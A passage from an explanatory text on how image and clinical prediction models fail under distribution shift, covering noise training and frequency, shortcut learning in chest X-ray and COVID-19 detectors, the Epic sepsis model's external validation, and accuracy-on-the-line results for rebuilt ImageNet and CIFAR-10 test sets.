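| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the images were compressed, the ordinary network lost less than 4 points on Gaussian noise, but the noise-trained network lost 27, nearly all it had gained from its training. This is probably because Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, while JPEG compression processes pixels in blocks, so the changes are no longer independent after compression. Networks trained on uniform noise failed in a similar way on salt-and-pepper noise, although in that case the noise was changed intentionally.

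This also makes published results harder to compare. Researchers who used the JPEG files would conclude that noise training helps only slightly against noise and does no harm in fog, while those who applied the corruptions directly would find a large benefit against noise and real harm in fog. Ford and colleagues point out that some earlier work, including the study of training on stylised images, used the JPEG files.

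### Why training on noise does harm in fog

When the researchers applied the corruptions directly, noise training raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 45.0% to 52.6%. These averages leave out Gaussian noise, since the network had trained on it, and three corruptions that they couldn't run. Most of the improvement comes from the two remaining kinds of noise. Without them, the average rises only from 46.4% to 49.4%. Noise training also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast by about 6 points each.

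The losses were larger on CIFAR-10-C. At the most severe reduction in contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained on mild Gaussian noise only 19.4%. Yet both training methods raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 76.3% to about 81%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed these serious losses.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained the trade-off by spatial frequency. Photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns, or low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it mainly disrupts fine detail, where the photograph is weak. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the coarse patterns. The paper proposed that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse patterns, which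 makes it more vulnerable when those change.

They tested this by adding a single wave pattern to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

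They also controlled which frequencies a network could use by putting a filter in front of it. On ImageNet, removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. Removing high frequencies instead lowered accuracy in fog to 40.3% and raised it in noise to 49.0%. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the filter directly changes the proposed cause. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear, since removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on every corruption, though by less on fog and contrast than on noise.

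### Whether frequency predicts failures on new corruptions

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise did not help in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at each frequency matches that of fog. This lowered accuracy in fog at all five severities, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. Accuracy fell even though the training made the network less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves, as intended.

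Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain little at those frequencies, but can't ignore low frequencies without losing most of the picture. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches real fog in the strength of each wave but not in how the waves line up, so it may not look much like fog to a network.

Training on a variety of changes worked better than training on noise alone. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an automated search selected to improve ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that also appear in the benchmark, and AutoAugment still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, lowering it only on pixelated images. They also trained networks on nearly all the corruptions and tested them on one they had left out. A network trained without impulse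 noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, scored 90% on it, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight types of image did far worse on the noise left out, perhaps because they were trained on only one other kind of noise.

Later studies found that frequency explains some failures but not others. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A corruption's frequencies are therefore not enough on their own to predict its effect.

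*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared several possible predictors of accuracy under shift. Networks did better when the frequencies of the shift were closer to those of their training augmentations. But no single measure, including ordinary test accuracy, was consistently the best predictor, and none explained much of the variation in accuracy on high-frequency corruptions of CIFAR-10. One measure did very well on a group of 33 CLIP models. It tracks how much a network's predictions change when the strengths of an image's frequencies shift towards those of another image. This result is weaker than it looks because the models were blends of just three pairs of networks in different proportions, and any property that changes steadily from one end of a blend to the other could correlate with accuracy.

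A more successful approach is to measure how similar a corruption is to the training augmentations in a network's internal representation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, passed images through a trained network before and after each transformation and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. They then measured the distance from each corruption to the most similar of 100,000 random samples of an augmentation. They used the most similar sample instead of the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

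Mintun and colleagues calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, it had a rank correlation above 0.6 with error, so combinations closer to the corruption generally produced more accurate networks. It predicted error poorly for brightness. The distance can be used to rank training methods but doesn't give their accuracy, and the forecaster must know the corruption in advance to calculate it.

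The researchers then made 30 new corruptions, used the same internal representation to pick the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their severity so that an ordinary network would do about equally well on both benchmarks. All seven augmentation methods they tested on ImageNet did worse on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, reduced error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set. The reduction fell from 5.7 points to 1.9 for training on stylised images, and from 17.1 to 9.4 for the best combination of methods. Networks that were robust for other reasons, such as more training data, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

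This suggests that much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from augmentations that happened to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. Researchers had tried to prevent this by leaving those corruptions out of training, but other augmentations can still resemble them. For instance, overlaid shifted copies of an image look much like motion blur.

### Fragile features

This leaves open why networks make errors in noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the training data contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is the correct label of image x. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after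 an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To test this, they made a small change to each CIFAR-10 image that caused an ordinary network to assign it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole new training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test set, where chance is 10%. The small changes must therefore have contained information that helps identify real cats.

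The altered images may have contained some visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues answered this objection with a second version, in which every image of a class received the same wrong label. All dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A network that relied on the visible features would have learned to give wrong answers, but the new network still scored 43.7% on the original test set.

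The experiments show that fragile features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Discussion and Author Responses* adds that a network won't necessarily pick up every fragile feature in its data.

This account doesn't conflict with that of Ford and colleagues, who take the error rate in noise as given and calculate how near the closest error should be. Their formula would hold equally well if the errors came from fragile features, too little data or poor training. Ilyas and colleagues accept that errors in noise naturally explain adversarial examples, but object that this leaves the errors in noise unexplained. They think adding noise during training works because it damages fragile features more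 than robust ones, so the network learns to rely less on the fragile ones.

If that is right, noise training should lower accuracy on clean images somewhat, since the network stops using features that help classify them. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 75.9% to 74.2% after training with noise up to σ = 0.4, and to 72.4% with noise up to σ = 0.8. This is only weak support, because a network that has to learn a harder task might lose accuracy anyway.

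Yin and colleagues found a plausible example of such a feature. They trained and tested a network on ImageNet photographs stripped of everything except the finest detail. People can hardly see anything in these images, but the network was more than 50% accurate. Fine detail therefore predicts the label well, but noise easily destroys that detail. For features like this, the frequency explanation and the fragile-features explanation describe the same weakness.

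Researchers were still debating the cause of adversarial examples in 2025. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. This explanation attributes adversarial examples more to how networks store what they learn and less to the patterns in the data.

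## Hospital models that failed at other hospitals

In the studies of noise, researchers created the shift themselves, so they knew exactly what it was. Shifts between hospitals occur naturally, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and the way staff record a diagnosis. When a model does worse at a new hospital, it is often hard to tell which difference is responsible.

Medical researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy, which can mislead when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

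### Pneumonia detectors that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each one on new patients from those two hospitals and on X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals that had supplied no training data for this task. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total.

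| Training data (AUC on each test set) | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Comparing both networks on the same patients shows the size of the loss most clearly. On Mount Sinai's patients, the NIH network scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network. On NIH's patients, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 lower than the NIH network. At Indiana, neither network scored significantly lower than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

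The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, 0.815, although its score also fell the most, from 0.931 on its own pooled test set. The 0.931 is misleading, since the same network scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. The pooled score can exceed both because it also compares sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other. Knowing the hospital helps with those comparisons, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

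A model can have a high AUC on pooled data from two hospitals even if it only identifies which hospital each X-ray came from. Suppose hospital A provides 1,000 X-rays, 360 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B provides 2,600, with 40 from patients with pneumonia. The model gives every X-ray from A a score of 1 and every X-ray from B a score of 0. Of the 400 patients with pneumonia, 90% are at A, and of the 3,200 without it, 80% are at B. For a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks them correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and ties them with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Its AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. Within either hospital, all X-rays get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model is useless to the doctors there.

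Zech and colleagues also ranked patients in the real data using only their hospital's pneumonia rate. This ranking had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, well above what any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

To use this trick, a network has to identify the hospital from the image. A network trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

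Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

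These results show that the clue was available, but not whether the pneumonia detectors used it. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
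|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap between the hospitals widened, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the rise in the pooled score is too large to be chance. Networks that used the hospital as a clue would be likely to produce such a rise. A developer who chose the network with the highest pooled score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

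But the sites differed in more than their pneumonia rates. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

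### Why training finds the shortcut

The X-ray case shows how a shortcut arises. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as a general problem and covers image recognition, language, learning agents and fairness.

Training adjusts a network's weights in whatever way reduces its error, whether that means detecting a metal token or an inflamed lung. The token looks nearly the same in thousands of images, while signs of pneumonia vary from patient to patient and may be faint, so a network can start to use the token after only small changes to its weights. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a general tendency of deep networks to learn easier features instead of meaningful ones when the easier features are enough to classify the examples correctly.

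After the network has learned the easy feature, training teaches it less about the hard one. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Let y be 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for one without, and let p be the predicted probability of pneumonia. Each training example changes a feature's weight in proportion to (y − p) times the feature's value. At the start of training, p may be about 0.5, so y − p is about 0.5 for a patient with pneumonia. If the token alone raises p to 0.99, y − p shrinks to 0.01. The example then changes every weight only one-fiftieth as much, including the weights on lung features that the model has barely begun to use.

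A shortcut does more damage the better it predicts the label. Knowing the hospital doesn't help distinguish Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia from those without it, so Zech and colleagues' joint network still had to learn about lungs. It did as well on Mount Sinai's patients as the network trained only there (0.805 and 0.802). If a shortcut predicted the label perfectly, the network could reduce its training error almost to zero without learning anything about the disease.

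As with texture on ImageNet, an ordinary internal test can't reveal that the network relies on the token, because the token predicts pneumonia just as well in the test images and so raises the test score. A larger test set only measures the inflated score more precisely. The usual precautions against memorisation don't help either, because the network has learned a pattern that holds throughout the data.

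The developers could have seen a warning before anyone tested the network in Indiana if they had scored each hospital separately. The fall from 0.931 to 0.733 and 0.805 was visible in data they already had. This check works only if the developer has recorded where each image came from and each source includes both sick and healthy patients.

### COVID-19 detectors trained on separate sources

Many COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 failed that second condition. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned. Its positive examples were 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific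 papers, and its negative examples came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays.

The detector did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained a detector on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both the positive and negative examples came from one region. This second detector also did well on images from its own dataset and badly on the other dataset. Shortcuts were still possible because the Spanish positives came from several hospitals, while the negatives came from only one, at a different time.

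A drop like this could have other causes, such as an overly complex network or concept shift. But simpler models, including a logistic regression, had just as large a gap. Concept shift was possible because X-rays chosen for publication probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so an infected patient's lungs could look normal. The gap remained, however, when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

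Researchers looked for shortcuts in models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained another pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

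The third and most direct method was to edit the images. The researchers swapped only the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The odds of COVID-19 that the model gave rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative image, where they usually appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. Random patches of the same size rarely had as much effect. The reported figures come from only a few images, so they show that markers and positioning could change the model's output but not how often they determined it.

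External validation, or testing a model on data from institutions not involved in its development, would have exposed the drop in 2020, since the Spanish images were already public. But it would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that in images from new hospitals, networks could still identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the external data, a model can use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their model's performance.

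Zech and colleagues give a clearer example of a shortcut that works on data from every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model that detects tubes might do well on any hospital's archives, yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in an emergency department. Researchers could discover this only by testing the model on X-rays taken before treatment, when doctors would use it.

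Developers can also search for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond only to a particular property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset with no detected shortcuts may still contain others, because each network detects only the shortcut it was built to find.

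According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike the X-ray detectors, which were research models, the Epic sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when independent researchers reported that it did poorly. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis. The model is a logistic regression that regularly calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents,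 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was not one of the three, and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

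The hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, which is within the range Epic suggested. The model issued alerts for 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%), so about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Many of the alerts gave doctors no new information, since the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

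Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold does not affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, so Epic reasonably answered the complaint about false alarms but did not explain the low AUC.

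### Definitions, timing and patients

Part of the explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. The Michigan team used clinical criteria. Changing the definition is a form of concept shift, even if the patients are identical. Singh added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

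Timing matters because Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also uses antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders them, the score can rise, and if sepsis is later diagnosed, the model appears to have predicted it. Researchers call this label leakage. As with the chest-tube shortcut, the order does predict the diagnosis, and does so at any hospital, but it comes too late to help because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

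Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. They used one model and one definition of sepsis for 77,582 stays at one hospital (again Michigan), and changed only which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. Earlier scores are based on less information, which may account for some of the fall.

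Changing which scores were counted was alone enough to change the AUC by 0.40, while Epic's and Michigan's figures differed by at most 0.20. That gap is therefore weak evidence that the model failed because Michigan's patients differed from those in its training data. Epic might have found a similar drop at its three original health systems if it had counted only the scores from before treatment.

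There is better evidence that a hospital's mix of patients also affects how well the model works. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, another University of Michigan report, describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's published AUCs at outside hospitals. But that range exaggerates the effect of changing hospitals, because its lowest value matches the Michigan figure that came from a stricter rule on timing.

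A hospital could have discovered the problem without putting any patient at risk by calculating scores in the background and later comparing them with its own records. It would also have had to decide in advance what counts as sepsis and when an alert is still useful, which the X-ray researchers did not have to do. The Michigan data that revealed the problem were complete by October 2019, the year after the model's release, but the results came out in June 2021.

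### Newer models at new hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a collection of decision trees, addressed criticisms of the first version's method, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for the new version were a good guide to its performance at these systems, where its AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth.

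The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study. Because all four health systems used the same definition and timing, this range is also the clearest evidence that the hospital itself affects performance. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff appeared to suspect sepsis, the new version kept most of its advantage, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. It therefore seems to rely much less on doctors' own suspicions.

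The new version did best where more cases of sepsis began in the emergency department, and less well at the two health systems that treat the most complex patients. Its scores were also not comparable between health systems. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold. False alarms remained common, since only 13% to 26% of patients above these thresholds had sepsis.

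The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood-count result, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, which made the new patients much more like its training data. The study therefore supports local adjustment but can't show how well the model would work without it.

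Other medical models have also held up reasonably well. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye disease where the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. The 2026 study notes that several other sepsis models have generally had higher reported AUCs than Epic's new version. One is Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a community healthcare setting.

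A model can also become less accurate over time at the institution where it was developed. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 detector that had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected between February 2020 and February 2021. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. A hospital may therefore need to revalidate a model as its patients, treatments and equipment change. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

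## New test sets for old benchmarks: accuracy drops that follow a line

Researchers tested the sepsis model and the X-ray networks at a handful of hospitals, too few to show whether the drops follow a rule. This is easier to study in image classification, because hundreds of trained models are public and anyone can run them on the same new images. Researchers who did this found that a model's accuracy on its original test set often predicts its accuracy on new images very closely.

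### Rebuilding two test sets

By 2019, researchers had tested models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost a decade and kept the designs that scored best, so some of the apparent progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets following the original procedures.

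For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 had come from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the images, a job CIFAR-10's creators had paid students to do. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr again for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original test images, so the researchers could choose ten new pictures per category with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals.

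Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since a score on 10,000 images is accurate to about one point.

The models' rankings barely changed on the new test sets. AlexNet was 64th among the ImageNet models on both the old and new sets, and the top model fell only to third, in a near tie. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its original accuracy minus 20.2 points on ImageNet, and 1.69 times minus 72.7 points on CIFAR-10. Both slopes are above 1, so better models lost fewer points. If overuse of the old test sets had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues concluded that overuse was an unlikely cause, although they noted that they could not have detected a loss of the same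 size for every model.

They suspected that the new images were harder, and built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates to check. On a set of the ten pictures in each category that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs from the same source therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

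### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new ImageNet pictures were not as clear as the old ones, even though matching the selection frequencies was supposed to make them so. The matching failed, they said, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture.

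Suppose that 80% of the Flickr candidates are unclear pictures, which half of all workers would select, and 20% are clear ones, which 90% would select. In ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most of the unclear pictures, the proportions are reversed. If seven out of ten workers selected a picture, it has an 89% chance of being unclear if it came from Flickr, but only a 34% chance if it came from ImageNet. Although both pictures were selected by 70% of the workers who saw them, the true selection frequency averages 54% for such Flickr pictures and 76% for such ImageNet pictures.

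Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' answers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 percentage points.

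They then estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. That figure depends on the shapes they assumed for the distributions, but another standard correction without that assumption left a drop of 4.6 points. Some of the remaining drop may also be bias, since they didn't model differences between strict and lenient workers.

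So most of the ImageNet drop seems to come from one measurable property of the pictures. Models still score about 12 points lower on the new set, but the drop is weaker evidence than it first appeared that a tiny, unidentifiable change in the data can badly hurt a classifier's accuracy. The correction does not cover CIFAR-10. After it is applied, the ImageNet models still fall on a line, but the slope drops from 1.13 to 1.01, so it is no longer clear that better models lose fewer points.

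### The line across more models and shifts

A straight line can't fit raw accuracies over an unlimited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so researchers usually rescale both axes before fitting one. The probit rescaling replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the normal probability function from the noise formula. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so equal steps on the rescaled axis cover fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%.

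The best CIFAR-10 network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on the new test set (98.4% to 95.5%), while an older method lost 12.5 (85.6% to 73.1%). On the probit scale, both fell by 0.45. Whether better models are more robust therefore depends partly on how one measures the drop in accuracy.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, rescaling accuracies with a function much like the probit. They fitted lines to 78 ordinary models and reported r², which is 1 when every point falls on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average across models. The r² was 1.00 on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames.

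*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including classifying satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs. The table gives some of the paper's fits on the probit scale.

| Training data | New test data | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (the rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
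| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, ImageNet pictures) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects | Altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |
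| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. Miller and colleagues also stopped some networks early in training and trained others on as little as 1% of the data, which moved them along the line but not off it. The fit was much poorer for some other shifts, including Gaussian noise and tissue slides from a new hospital.

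A high r² is easier to reach when the models range from poor to excellent, as they do in many of these comparisons. It doesn't mean the line can predict which of two good models with almost equal scores will do better on the new test set.

### Forecasting a fourth model from three

Recht and colleagues published enough accuracy figures to try a forecast. Suppose a developer knows the accuracy of three ImageNet models on both the original and new test sets and wants to predict how accurate a fourth, PNASNet, will be on the new one.

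| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original, rescaled | New, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.164 | −0.151 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.650 | 0.303 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.782 | 0.440 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | ? | 0.950 | ? |

The least-squares line through the first three models is

new = 0.949 × original − 0.308,

with both accuracies rescaled. For PNASNet this gives 0.949 × 0.950 − 0.308 = 0.594. Undoing the rescaling gives Φ(0.594), or 72.4%. Its measured accuracy was 72.2%. Simply subtracting the average drop of the other three models would have given 70.9%.

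The rescaling matters more for models whose accuracy is far from the rest. An older method based on hand-designed image features scored 35.1% on the original test set and 24.1% on the new one. The rescaled line predicts 25.1% for the new set, and a line through the raw percentages predicts 21.6%.

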